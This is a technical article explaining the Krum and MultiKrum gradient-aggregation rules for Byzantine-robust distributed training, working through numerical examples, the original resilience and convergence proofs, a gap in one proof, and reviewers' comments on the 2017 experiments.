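# Krum, MultiKrum and Bulyan: choosing gradients by pairwise distance in distributed training

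## Training across many machines when some may be faulty or hostile

Krum, MultiKrum and Bulyan are procedures for training one machine-learning model on many computers when some of those computers may send wrong results. Each procedure measures the distances between the corrections to the model that the computers propose, and keeps the corrections that have many others close by. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) introduced Krum and its extension, MultiKrum. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) added Bulyan. All three replace one step of ordinary distributed training, in which a central machine averages what the others send.

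### Gradients and the synchronous round

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a list x of d numbers, where d can run into the hundreds of billions. A cost function Q(x) measures how wrong the model's answers are for a given x. The gradient of Q at x is also a list of d numbers, one per parameter, and it points in the direction that raises the cost fastest. Training moves x a short way in the opposite direction, then repeats from the new x. The learning rate, written γ, scales each step.

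Computing the exact gradient requires a pass over the whole data set at every step, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a few random examples. One example gives a very noisy estimate, so practitioners average over a mini-batch of B examples, which divides the standard deviation by the square root of B. The review *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) gives SGD the central role in large-scale learning.

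To spread the work, one machine, the server, holds the parameters, and n other machines, the workers, compute gradients. In round t the server sends the current parameters xₜ to every worker. Each worker draws its own mini-batch, computes a gradient Vᵢ from it and sends Vᵢ back. The server waits for all of them, combines them with some function F, the aggregation rule, and updates the model:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γₜ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

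F is ordinarily the plain average. The n workers then behave like one machine with a mini-batch as large as all of theirs combined, as Chen, Pan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD*. In asynchronous training, the server instead updates the model whenever any gradient arrives. This avoids waiting for slow machines, but many gradients are then computed using parameters that the server has since changed. The original analysis of Krum assumes synchronous rounds, and if a worker sends nothing, the server counts its gradient as zero.

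### Byzantine workers

Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning*, list the milder ways a machine in a distributed system can fail: it may crash, ignore some requests, or answer too early or too late. A Byzantine worker may do any of these things, or answer on time with any d numbers. The term comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease on the "Byzantine generals problem". Blanchard and colleagues name software bugs, network asynchrony and biases in a worker's local data as possible causes, in addition to malice.

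The analysis assumes the worst case, in which the Byzantine workers are attackers who know the aggregation rule, see the honest gradients before choosing their own, and act together. El Mhamdi and colleagues specify that an attacker cannot change anything on the server, impersonate an honest worker or delay its messages. The attacker can affect training only through the content of the gradients that the Byzantine workers send.

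Let f be the number of Byzantine workers that a rule is set to withstand. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) show in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that no rule can keep its worst-case error bounded unless n > 2f. For example, if exactly half the workers are Byzantine, they can send a second cluster of gradients, as large and as tight as the honest one, anywhere they like, and the server cannot tell which cluster is honest.

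An older remedy for such faults in distributed computing is replication, in which several machines carry out the same operations and the correct majority outvotes the rest. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the preprint of the Krum paper, explains why replication suits training badly. If all workers process the same examples, each repeats the whole computation, so there is no gain from distributing it. If the workers only vote on an update that one of them proposes, they cannot check that the proposer computed it from real data. The server therefore has to judge the gradients by their values.

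Choosing gradients by distance relies on two assumptions. The first is that the server works correctly. Most of the literature assumes this, though replicating the server could remove the need for it. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) presents a system with a proof of convergence for the case where servers can be Byzantine too. The second assumption is that honest workers draw their examples independently from the same data. Their gradients then equal the true gradient on average and differ only because of random sampling, so they should form a cluster that a distance-based rule can detect. This assumption is reasonable for a data centre in which every machine reads from one data set. It is much less reasonable for federated learning, where the workers are phones and personal computers that hold their owners' data. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin,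 Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives this setting as a reason for worrying about Byzantine faults.

### Why averaging fails

One Byzantine worker is enough to defeat the average, and Blanchard and colleagues prove this for every weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights. Write the rule as F = λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ, and let U be any vector that an attacker would like the server to use. If worker n sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

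then substituting this into F gives F = U.

Suppose seven workers are training a model with a single parameter. Six honest workers send gradients of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so the true gradient is probably near 1. The seventh sends −76. The sum is then −70 and the average is −10, so the server takes a step about ten times too long in the wrong direction. The seventh worker could have produced any other average just as easily by sending a different number.

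The server could solve the problem by setting the seventh worker's weight to zero, but it would have to know which worker to exclude. A hostile worker that cannot see the other gradients can still attack almost as well, because it can compute an honest gradient itself and use that to estimate the others. A simple filter on size might catch −76 among numbers around 1, but it offers limited protection. Yin and colleagues found that Byzantine gradients of moderate size are hard to detect and can still do significant damage, even when few workers send them.

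### Choosing the gradient closest to all the others

A natural fix is to pick one of the n gradients instead of combining them, choosing the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. An outlier is far from the others, so its sum is large. This works with one Byzantine worker. The rule always picks the gradient closest to the average, which is −10 in the example above. The attacker's −76 is 66 away from it and the honest gradients are about 11 away, so the rule returns 0.8, an honest gradient.

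For any candidate U, the sum of its squared distances to V₁, …, Vₙ equals n times its squared distance to their average, plus a term that is the same for every candidate. The rule therefore returns the gradient nearest the average, and a Byzantine worker can move that average. A lone attacker fails because the gradient it sends to move the average ends up too far from the average to be chosen. Two Byzantine workers can succeed if one sends a distant gradient that shifts the average and the other sends the shifted average itself, which the rule then chooses.

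Suppose five of the seven workers are honest and send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, while the two Byzantine workers send −65 and −10. The average of all seven gradients is −10. The gradient −10 has a total squared distance of about 3,630 to the others. The best honest gradient, 0.8, has a total of about 4,447, nearly all of it due to the −65, so the rule returns −10. With more Byzantine workers, all but one can send extreme gradients to shift the average, and the last can send a gradient close to that average. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that the rule tolerates only one Byzantine worker.

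If the server adds up plain distances instead of squared ones, the same seven numbers give 0.9, because one remote point then counts for much less. El Mhamdi and colleagues treat this unsquared version, the medoid, as a separate rule. The squared version is still worth studying because the cause of its failure is so clear. The score of an honest gradient includes its distance to gradients that an attacker can place anywhere.

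### Choosing the tightest group

The other early idea is to find a majority of gradients that are close together. The server lists every group of n − f gradients and finds each group's diameter, the largest distance between two of its members. It then averages the group with the smallest diameter. El Mhamdi and colleagues call this rule Brute. It resembles an older estimator in robust statistics, Rousseeuw's minimal volume ellipsoid of 1985.

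In the example with two Byzantine workers, there are 21 groups of five. The honest group has a diameter of 0.4, and every group containing −10 or −65 has a diameter of at least 10.8, so the server chooses the honest group and gets its average, 1.0. A Byzantine gradient can enter the chosen group only if it is close to honest gradients, and then it does little harm.

At least one group of n − f gradients, with diameter D, is entirely honest. The rule picks the group with the smallest diameter, so the chosen group's diameter is at most D. Because n > 2f, the two groups share at least one gradient, so any member of one lies within 2D of any member of the other. The groups differ in at most f of their n − f members, so their averages lie at most 2f/(n − f) · D apart. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) give this bound in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of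 Momentums* and show that no rule can guarantee less than half of it. They use the rule's later name, Minimum Diameter Averaging, as does *Fast Multidimensional Approximate Agreement with Optimal Resilience Using Ball Validity* (2026), which still uses the rule for comparison.

The number of groups, n!/(f!(n − f)!), can be too large to search. For n = 57 and f = 27 it is about 1.4 × 10¹⁶. El Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that a server checking a billion groups a second would need more than five months for one round, and training may need many thousands of rounds. Small cases are practical, since 25 workers with f = 5 make only 53,130 groups. Farhadkhani and colleagues ran the rule in their experiments only where the count stayed manageable.

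Krum takes something from each idea. It ranks individual gradients, so the server doesn't have to list groups of them. It scores each gradient only by the distances to its nearest neighbours, so gradients far from it don't affect its score.

### The coordinate-wise median

Another family of rules does not measure distances between gradients. The best known is the coordinate-wise median. The server takes the median of the first number in every gradient, then of the second, and so on through all d. Yin and colleagues analysed it together with the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the largest and smallest values at each coordinate and averages the rest. As long as honest workers are the majority, the median at each coordinate stays between two honest values. In the seven-worker example, the median is 0.9. The coordinate-wise median usually combines values from different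 workers into a gradient that no worker sent, whereas Krum returns one worker's whole gradient.

### What protection costs

A server that always outputs zero, whatever the workers send, is safe from Byzantine gradients but useless for training, as Yin and colleagues remark. A range of rules falls between this extreme and simple averaging, and the protection they offer has two drawbacks.

One drawback of comparing every pair of gradients is that the time it takes grows with the square of the number of gradients, while averaging them needs only a single pass.

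The server also throws away honest work, which is easiest to see when nobody attacks. Suppose each of the n workers holds N examples. For problems with strongly convex losses, Yin and colleagues prove that no method can achieve an error of lower order than (f/n + 1/√n)/√N, where f is the number of Byzantine workers present. With f = 0, this bound becomes 1/√(nN), the usual error rate from pooling all the workers' data. If a method's result is only as accurate as one honest worker's, its error stays at 1/√N however many workers take part. With 100 honest workers, that is on the order of ten times the bound.

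Chen and colleagues measured how averaging fewer gradients per round affects training, though they were concerned with slow machines and had no attackers. When they trained Inception, an image classifier, halving the number of gradients from 100 to 50 raised the rounds needed to converge from about 76,200 to about 137,500. These figures are a rough guide to what a distance-based filter would lose, because such a filter does not drop gradients at random. In the reviews that NIPS published of *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the first reviewer granted that Krum works well against Byzantine workers but objected that it slows training down.

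## Krum, 2017: choosing the gradient closest to its neighbours

Blanchard and colleagues named their nearest-neighbour rule after Krum, a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire around the end of the eighth century. The server needs a value for f before training starts, because f determines how many neighbours count towards each gradient's score.

### The algorithm

In each round the server receives the gradients V₁, …, Vₙ and does the following:

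1. It computes the squared distance ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖² between every pair of gradients.
2. For each Vᵢ, it finds the n − f − 2 other gradients closest to Vᵢ. These are the neighbours of Vᵢ.
3. It adds up the squared distances from Vᵢ to its neighbours. The sum is the Krum score, s(i).
4. It returns the gradient with the lowest score. If several gradients share the lowest score, it takes the one from the worker with the smallest identifier.

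Every gradient has n − 1 others around it, so each score leaves out the f + 1 farthest.

Suppose n = 7 and f = 2, and the model has one parameter. Five honest workers send 0.7, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6, and two Byzantine workers send 9 and 10. Each gradient then has 7 − 2 − 2 = 3 neighbours.

| Gradient | Neighbours | Squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 | 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.36 | 0.61 |
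| 1.0 | 1.1, 0.7, 1.3 | 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 1.3, 0.7 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 1.3 | 1.1, 1.0, 1.6 | 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 1.6 | 1.3, 1.1, 1.0 | 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.36 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 10, 1.6, 1.3 | 1 + 54.76 + 59.29 | 115.05 |
| 10 | 9, 1.6, 1.3 | 1 + 70.56 + 75.69 | 147.25 |

Krum returns 1.0. The mean of the honest gradients is 1.14, and the plain average of all seven gradients is 3.53. Each Byzantine gradient has only one near neighbour, the other Byzantine gradient. The other two neighbours counted in its score must be honest gradients, which are more than seven units away. If the Byzantine workers sent 9,000 and 10,000 instead, the average would rise to about 2,715, but the honest gradients' scores and Krum's choice would not change.

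Sending distant gradients is a poor attack on Krum, and the same two workers can do better by copying an honest gradient. If both send 1.6, the honest gradient 1.6 gains two neighbours at distance zero. Its score falls from 0.70 to 0.09, the lowest of all, and Krum returns 1.6. An honest worker did compute that value, but it is the honest value farthest from the honest mean. Byzantine workers can therefore influence which honest gradient Krum selects, which complicates the proof below.

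### Why n must be at least 2f + 3

A Byzantine gradient can have at most f − 1 other Byzantine gradients near it. If n = 2f + 1, each score counts only f − 1 neighbours, so f Byzantine workers can make the server take any vector they like by all sending that vector, which gives each of them a score of zero. With five workers and f = 2, for example, each score is the distance to a single neighbour, and two identical gradients score lower than any honest gradients that differ from one another.

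With n = 2f + 2 this attack no longer works, because each score counts f neighbours and a Byzantine gradient must have at least one honest neighbour. An honest gradient, however, might have only Byzantine neighbours. The proof by Blanchard and colleagues divides by the number of honest gradients among the winner's neighbours, which therefore must not be zero. Up to f of the n − f − 2 neighbours may be Byzantine, which leaves at least n − 2f − 2 honest ones. This minimum is 1 or more when n ≥ 2f + 3, which the paper writes as 2f + 2 < n.

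The preprint leaves open whether a smaller n could suffice. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) changed the score to leave out f gradients instead of f + 1, and proved a guarantee for every f below n/2. The difference is small in practice. With 100 workers, the original rule allows f up to 48, and no rule can handle more than 49.

### What the rule is supposed to guarantee

Blanchard and colleagues needed a property that an aggregation rule could have whatever the Byzantine workers send, and that would be enough for training to succeed. They call it (α, f)-Byzantine resilience. Let g be the true gradient and let G stand for a random honest gradient, so that G equals g on average. Suppose n − f workers draw their gradients independently from the distribution of G, and the other f workers, in any positions on the list, send vectors that may depend on all the honest ones. For an angle α of at least 0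 and less than 90 degrees, the rule F is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if it meets two conditions:

(i) ⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0

(ii) for r = 2, 3 and 4, E‖F‖ʳ is at most a linear combination of products of the moments of G, where the exponents in each product add up to r.

E means the average over the random examples that honest workers draw, and ‖v‖ is the length of the vector v. The inner product ⟨a, b⟩ multiplies the matching coordinates of a and b and adds up the results. It is positive exactly when the vectors are less than 90 degrees apart, so condition (i) means that the server steps downhill on average.

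To prove condition (i) for a rule, it is enough to show that its expected output E F lies within some distance r < ‖g‖ of the true gradient g. The inner product of E F with g is then at least ‖g‖² − r‖g‖, and setting sin α = r/‖g‖ turns this bound into condition (i). Geometrically, E F lies in a ball of radius r around g that does not contain zero, and α is the widest angle that any vector in the ball can make with g.

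Condition (ii) excludes rules that are right on average but far off in every round. A rule that returned g plus a million in half the rounds and g minus a million in the other half would satisfy condition (i), but the model would jump back and forth too much to learn. The convergence proof needs bounds on moments up to the fourth because it tracks the square of ‖xₜ‖².

The NIPS abstract argues that Krum is the first provably Byzantine-resilient algorithm for distributed SGD. The preprint compares it with two 2016 papers by Su and Vaidya. One covered only models with a single parameter, and the other covered several dimensions but only a finite set of possible states. Methods from distributed computing by which machines agree on a vector were also impractical, since the one the preprint cites takes each machine on the order of nᵈ operations, and d can be in the billions.

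### The proof, step by step

The expected squared distance between an honest gradient and the true gradient g is dσ², where σ² is the average variance per coordinate. The typical distance is therefore √d·σ. The expected squared distance between two independent honest gradients is 2dσ². The proof bounds the distance between Krum's expected output and g.

It first replaces g with the mean of the honest gradients among the winner's neighbours, which is easier to compare against. It then bounds the distance from the winner to that mean, in two cases. Replacing g in this way is open to question, as the next part discusses.

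If the winner is honest, its squared distance to the mean of its honest neighbours is at most the average of its squared distances to them. Those neighbours are the honest gradients closest to it, so for any particular honest worker this average is at most 2dσ² in expectation. Any of the n − f honest workers might win, so the proof adds up the bound for all of them, which gives 2(n − f)dσ².

If the winner is Byzantine, its distribution can be anything. But its score is no higher than the score s(i) of any honest gradient Vᵢ, so it is enough to bound s(i). Part of s(i) comes from distances between Vᵢ and other honest gradients, which can be bounded. The rest comes from Byzantine neighbours of Vᵢ, and to bound their distances the proof uses the f + 1 gradients that the score of Vᵢ leaves out. At most f of them can be Byzantine, so at least one is honest. By definition, it is at least as far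 from Vᵢ as every neighbour, so its distance from Vᵢ bounds every distance in the score. In the seven-worker example, the score of the gradient 1.6 leaves out 0.7, 9 and 10. The honest one among them, 0.7, is 0.9 away, so every neighbour of 1.6, honest or Byzantine, is at most 0.9 away.

The proof does not identify the honest gradient that Vᵢ leaves out, so it adds up the expected squared distances from Vᵢ to all n − f − 1 other honest gradients. It then divides by n − 2f − 2, the smallest possible number of honest neighbours, and adds up the result over all f Byzantine workers that might win. Together with the honest case this gives

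‖E Krum − g‖² ≤ η(n, f)² · dσ²

η(n, f) = √( 2 · ( n − f + [ f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ] / (n − 2f − 2) ) )

Krum therefore satisfies condition (i) whenever η(n, f)·√d·σ < ‖g‖, with sin α = η(n, f)·√d·σ / ‖g‖. Condition (ii) follows from the same comparison of scores, because any Byzantine gradient that Krum selects has length at most a constant times the sum of the honest gradients' lengths.

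For n = 19 and f = 4, the fraction inside the formula is (4 · 13 + 16 · 14)/9, or about 30.7. Adding n − f = 15 and doubling gives 91.3, and η is the square root of that, about 9.6. The true gradient must be more than about 9.6 times as long as the typical error of a worker's gradient. With f = 0 the formula reduces to √(2n), which is about 6.2 for 19 workers. At f = 8, the largest value that 19 workers allow, η is about 38.

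Workers can reduce their error by using larger mini-batches, but this can take a lot of computation. Suppose the error from a single example is ten times as long as the true gradient, which is possible late in training. With 19 workers and f = 4, each worker would need more than 9,100 examples per round to satisfy the condition. Adding workers weakens the guarantee under this bound, even if they are all honest, because η grows in proportion to n when f is a fixed share of n, and like √n when f stays constant. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether η could be made smaller.

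### Neighbours that depend on the draw

The first step of the proof replaces g with the mean of the winner's honest neighbours. The preprint justifies this step by noting that every honest gradient equals g on average. That is true of a worker picked before the gradients arrive, but Krum picks the winner and its neighbours based on the gradients' values, and the mean of gradients picked this way can be far from g.

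Suppose each honest gradient is 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, so the true gradient is 1. Five honest workers draw from this distribution and two Byzantine workers send 0. At least four of the seven gradients are 0 in more than 99.9 per cent of rounds. In those rounds Krum returns 0 and the winner's honest neighbours are all 0, so the expected value of their mean is far below 1. The equality used in the first line of the proof is therefore false, although the example does not contradict the theorem, because the noise is three times the gradient and the condition on η fails.

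*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) raises a closely related problem in an appendix. It points out that even an honest winner "depends on the sampling", so we cannot assume it has the same error as a worker fixed in advance. A footnote adds that the original analysis of Krum overlooked this. The criticism fits the preprint's informal account of the proof, which calls the honest case easy on the ground that the winner has the same distribution as any honest gradient. The example of two Byzantine workers copying 1.6 shows why it does not. In the formal proof, though, Blanchard and colleagues add up the bound over all n − f honest workers, which covers every way of choosing the winner but not the choice of its neighbours.

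One repair is to assume that the gradient Krum selects has the largest error of any honest gradient. The 2020 appendix shows that this can multiply the error bound by a factor as large as the number of gradients, and that the factor is unavoidable in some cases, such as when gradients are nearly always zero but on rare occasions large. The appendix then proves a bound without this factor for a server that averages small random groups of gradients before applying Krum. The proof requires fewer than a quarter of the group averages to be contaminated. If 15 per cent are, the expected squared error is at most about 13 times the expected squared distance between two clean averages, however many averages there are.

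A simpler repair, which works for every f that Krum allows, compares the winner with the mean of all the honest gradients, V̄, instead of the mean of its neighbours. Which workers are honest does not depend on the values they draw, so V̄ equals g on average. The honest variance, v, is the average squared distance of the honest gradients from V̄. The argument has three steps.

- The score of an honest gradient is at most the sum of its squared distances to all the other honest gradients. Averaged over the honest workers, this sum is 2(n − f)v. The winner has the lowest score of all, so its score is at most 2(n − f)v too.
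- At least n − 2f − 2 of the winner's neighbours are honest. The average squared distance from the winner to these neighbours is therefore at most 2(n − f)v/(n − 2f − 2). Their own average squared distance from V̄ is at most (n − f)v/(n − 2f − 2).
- The squared distance from the winner to V̄ is at most twice its squared distance to any neighbour plus twice that neighbour's squared distance to V̄. Averaging over the honest neighbours gives

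‖Krum − V̄‖² ≤ 6(n − f)/(n − 2f − 2) · v

This inequality holds for any gradients at all, so it doesn't matter how the server came to choose the winner or its neighbours. *Fixing by Mixing* gives the same kind of bound, also with the constant 6, for its slightly different score, and Bareilles and colleagues have since tightened it. Taking the average over the honest workers' random draws gives

‖E Krum − g‖² ≤ 6(n − f − 1)/(n − 2f − 2) · dσ²

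For f ≥ 1, the factor on the right is at most η(n, f)², so the condition on η is still sufficient even though the proof by Blanchard and colleagues has a gap. The condition is also much stricter than necessary, because the square root of the new factor is much smaller than η.

| Workers n | Byzantine workers f | η(n, f) | Factor from comparing with all honest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 6.2 | 2.5 |
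| 19 | 4 | 9.6 | 3.1 |
| 19 | 8 | 38.0 | 7.7 |
| 190 | 40 | 69.5 | 2.9 |

With 190 workers and f = 40, the original condition requires a gradient almost 70 times as long as the typical error, while the new one requires a gradient less than 3 times as long. The new condition shows that the factor does not have to grow with the number of workers, which the preprint left as an open question. In the earlier example of 19 workers with very noisy gradients, the required mini-batch falls from more than 9,100 examples to about 930.

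### Convergence, and what happens near a minimum

Being resilient in a single round does not by itself mean that training succeeds. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the gradient ∇Q(xₜ) converges to zero with probability 1 when a server trains with Krum, under five assumptions:

- The cost Q is never negative and has three continuous derivatives.
- The learning rates γₜ add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as with γₜ = 1/t.
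- Honest gradients are correct on average, and their second to fourth moments grow no faster than the matching powers of ‖x‖.
- One angle α below 90 degrees works everywhere, so that η(n, f)·√d·σ(x) ≤ ‖∇Q(x)‖·sin α at every x.
- Far from the origin, the gradient stays above some minimum length and points roughly away from the origin, within an angle β smaller than 90 degrees minus α.

The proof first shows that the parameters stay bounded. Far from the origin, Krum's expected output makes an angle of at most α + β with the parameter vector x. This angle is less than 90 degrees, so subtracting the output moves the model back towards the origin on average. Random fluctuations can push it outwards, but their total effect is finite because the squares of the learning rates have a finite sum.

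Once the parameters stay in a bounded region, each round lowers the loss on average by at least γₜ(1 − sin α)‖∇Q(xₜ)‖², apart from a term proportional to γₜ². The loss can't fall below zero, so these reductions have a finite sum. Because the learning rates γₜ add up to infinity, that sum can be finite only if the gradient shrinks towards zero.

The fourth assumption is hard to meet. At a minimum of the cost function the gradient is zero, so the assumption requires σ to be zero there too, which means every honest worker must compute exactly the same gradient. Real mini-batches usually give different gradients even at a minimum, because examples that the model gets wrong pull the parameters in opposing directions. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge this and give their theorem a weaker reading, in which the parameters reach a region where ‖∇Q‖ ≤ η(n, f)·√d·σ and the cost function is "almost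 flat".

How flat that is depends on the noise. For example, the one-parameter cost Q(x) = x²/2 has gradient x and its minimum at 0. If the gradient from a single example has a standard deviation of 1, then with 19 workers, f = 4 and one example per worker, the original bound ensures progress only while x is more than 9.6 from the minimum. With 100 examples per worker, this distance falls to 0.96, and the tighter factor reduces it to 0.31. Halving it would take four times as many examples in every round.

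SGD without attackers does not have this problem. Its gradients are also noisy near a minimum, but the errors point in different directions from round to round, and smaller learning rates let them cancel. Byzantine workers can prevent this. Near x = 0 the honest gradients fall on both sides of zero, and the attackers can copy one of the largest in every round, as in the example with 1.6. Krum's output is then biased in the same direction each time, and reducing the learning rate only makes the model drift more slowly.

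In *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) examine the requirement that noise be small relative to the gradient, which they call the variance-to-norm condition. They point out that nobody can check (α, f)-Byzantine resilience directly, because it depends on vectors that Byzantine workers can choose freely, so researchers check this condition instead. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training may still work when it fails, although the proof no longer applies.

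Their own interest was in workers that deliberately add random noise to their gradients to protect the privacy of their data. This noise doesn't shrink near a minimum, and Guerraoui and colleagues prove that no aggregation rule can then satisfy the condition everywhere. They replace it with a version that has to hold only where the gradient is longer than some threshold τ. Assuming also that gradients are bounded and change smoothly with x, and with learning rates of 1/√t, they prove that after T rounds

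the smallest value of E‖∇Q(xₜ)‖² over all rounds t ≤ T is at most the larger of τ² and a term that shrinks like log T/√T.

This turns the informal reading of 2017 into a theorem without needing the assumption about what happens far from the origin. The result is still modest because it covers the best round, not the last one, and a server that receives only noisy and possibly false gradients cannot easily identify the best round. A note at the start of the paper calls (α, f)-Byzantine resilience a restrictive model and refers readers to an improved analysis based on a more general definition.

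### The original attack experiments

The 2017 conference paper also tested Krum against plain averaging. One task was to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a set of 60,000 images, with a multilayer perceptron, a basic type of neural network. Another used spambase, a set of 4,601 emails for training spam filters. In the attack tests, up to a third of the workers were Byzantine. Some attackers were omniscient, meaning that they had a good estimate of the true gradient, and they sent the opposite vector multiplied by a large factor. Averaging failed under attack, while models trained with Krum continued to learn. Without attackers, Krum had a higher error than averaging.

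The three reviews on the NIPS website disagree about how much this proved. The second reviewer considered Krum resilient in theory and "reasonably so in practice", but had not checked the analysis. The third reviewer, who voted against the paper, accepted that one-third is a standard share of faulty machines in tests of distributed systems, but thought it far too high for machine learning and expected averaging to remain competitive at realistic failure rates. That is plausible for machines that crash or make small mistakes, but wrong for deliberate attackers, since a single worker can set the average to any vector.

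The same reviewer made a stronger objection about scale. An ordinary workstation could train on data sets of this size, or even on millions of examples, so a distributed system was unnecessary. The reviewer asked for an application that needed many machines, a third of which could plausibly be hostile, and found none in the paper or the authors' reply. The second reviewer suggested training a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, as a more demanding next step.

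The second reviewer questioned an experiment that compared errors after 500 rounds with mini-batches of up to 100 examples. That is at most 50,000 examples, less than one pass through MNIST, so the experiment compared the methods early in training and did not show how they would compare near convergence. The reviewer also asked why honest workers used mini-batches of only 3 examples, a size that seemed arbitrary.

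The mini-batch size also affects whether the 2017 theorem applies to these experiments. When exactly a third of the workers are Byzantine, η is at least 11.2 for any number of workers. With mini-batches of 3, the theorem's condition then holds only if the error in a single example's gradient is less than about 15 per cent of the true gradient's length. Neural networks rarely have gradients that accurate, especially late in training. The theorem therefore probably does not explain Krum's success in these tests, which suggests that the rule can work well even when the theorem's condition is not met.

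The first reviewer asked whether the gap between Krum's error and that of averaging is bounded. The inequality for ‖Krum − V̄‖² bounds this gap for a single round without attackers, because V̄ is then the plain average. With 19 workers and f = 4, the distance between Krum's output and the average is at most about 3.2 times the square root of the honest gradients' variance, which measures their typical spread.

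Krum is well suited to resisting the omniscient attack used in the tests. The attack reverses the true gradient and multiplies it by a large factor, so the result is far from the honest gradients, has few close neighbours and gets a high score. In the seven-worker example, the distant values 9 and 10 had no effect on the honest scores, while two copies of 1.6 changed the output. Tests with distant gradients do not measure how much damage Byzantine workers could do by staying close to the honest ones.

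## MultiKrum, 2017 to 2026: averaging several chosen gradients

Krum returns one worker's gradient and discards the other n − 1, although most of them are honest. MultiKrum chooses m gradients with low Krum scores and returns their average, so m = 1 gives Krum. Two procedures are called MultiKrum, and they can return different results for the same gradients.

### Two procedures with one name

In their March 2017 preprint, Blanchard and colleagues select the m gradients one at a time. The server runs Krum, removes the selected gradient from the list, and runs Krum again on the rest until it has m gradients to average. Because f stays the same, each removal reduces the number of neighbours in a score by one.

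The other procedure computes all n scores once and averages the m gradients with the lowest scores. This is now the usual version, though the preprint mentions it only as an alternative. Bouhata and colleagues describe the MultiKrum in the Krum paper's experiments as scoring each vector the way Krum does. In Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning, *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum* adds up each update's squared distances to its n − f − 2 closest neighbours and selects the updates with the lowest sums.

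In the seven-worker example, the honest workers send 0.7, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6, the Byzantine workers send 9 and 10, and f = 2. The honest gradients, ordered from lowest score to highest, are 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 0.7 and 1.6. If the server scores the gradients only once, averaging the three with the lowest scores (m = 3) gives (1.0 + 1.1 + 1.3)/3 = 1.13. Averaging the lowest five (m = 5) gives 1.14, the mean of the honest gradients.

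Repeating Krum works differently. It first picks 1.0, as before. Among the six gradients left, each score counts only two neighbours, and Krum picks 1.3. Among the remaining five, each score counts only one neighbour, and 0.7 and 1.1 tie. If the Byzantine workers had both sent 9, each of their gradients would have a score of zero in this third round, so Krum would pick 9 and the average would be 3.77. Scoring only once would still give an average of 1.13.

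Blanchard and colleagues avoid this failure by requiring n − m > 2f + 2, which rules out any repetition with seven workers and f = 2. Repetition also multiplies the computation by m, according to the preprint.

*CoSIFL* (2025) still describes the older procedure, in which Multi-Krum selects clients until fewer than twice the number of malicious ones remain. But its version also sums each client's distances to all the others, which neither procedure does. Two papers that report results for "Multi-Krum" may therefore have tested different rules. From here on, MultiKrum means the version that scores the gradients only once.

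### How many gradients to average

If f workers are Byzantine and m is greater than n − f, the server runs out of honest gradients and has to include a Byzantine one, however far away it is. In the seven-worker example, m = 6 brings in the 9 and raises the average to 2.45. The limit m ≤ n − f is therefore unavoidable. Published guarantees set limits at or below it. For 100 workers they are:

| f | Repeated Krum (2017) | Scoring once (2019 proof) | Scoring once (2026 proof) |
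|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77 | 88 | 90 |
| 30 | 37 | 68 | 70 |
| 45 | 7 | 53 | 55 |

The middle column follows the rule m ≤ n − f − 2 from *AGGREGATHOR* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019), which describes a system for Byzantine-resilient training built on TensorFlow. *AGGREGATHOR* recommends the largest safe m, because a small m slows training. Calicarpa's *Krum / Multi-Krum*, the documentation of a software library, also gives n − f − 2 as the default m.

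A large m can also help against attackers. Suppose both Byzantine workers copy the honest gradient 1.6, the attack that defeated Krum in the same example. The three gradients equal to 1.6 then have the lowest scores, so with m = 3 MultiKrum averages only those three and returns 1.6, as Krum does. With m = 5 the server also includes 1.0 and 1.1, and the average falls to 1.38. The honest mean is 1.14, so the error drops from 0.46 to 0.24.

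Averaging more gradients can also include one that Krum would have ignored. If both Byzantine workers send 1.9, Krum still returns 1.0, which is 0.14 from the honest mean. The five gradients with the lowest scores are now 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and one of the two copies of 1.9, so MultiKrum with m = 5 returns their mean, 1.38, which has a larger error. Whether averaging helps therefore depends on the attack, and a guarantee has to hold for the worst attack.

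### The resilience proofs of 2017 and 2019

The preprint briefly sketches a proof that repeated Krum is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient for large enough n, meaning that its expected output points roughly along the true gradient. The sketch applies the theorem for choosing one gradient to all n gradients, then to the remaining n − 1, and so on. But the theorem requires the honest gradients to be independent random draws, and those left after the first choice are not, because Krum removes a gradient based on how close it is to the others.

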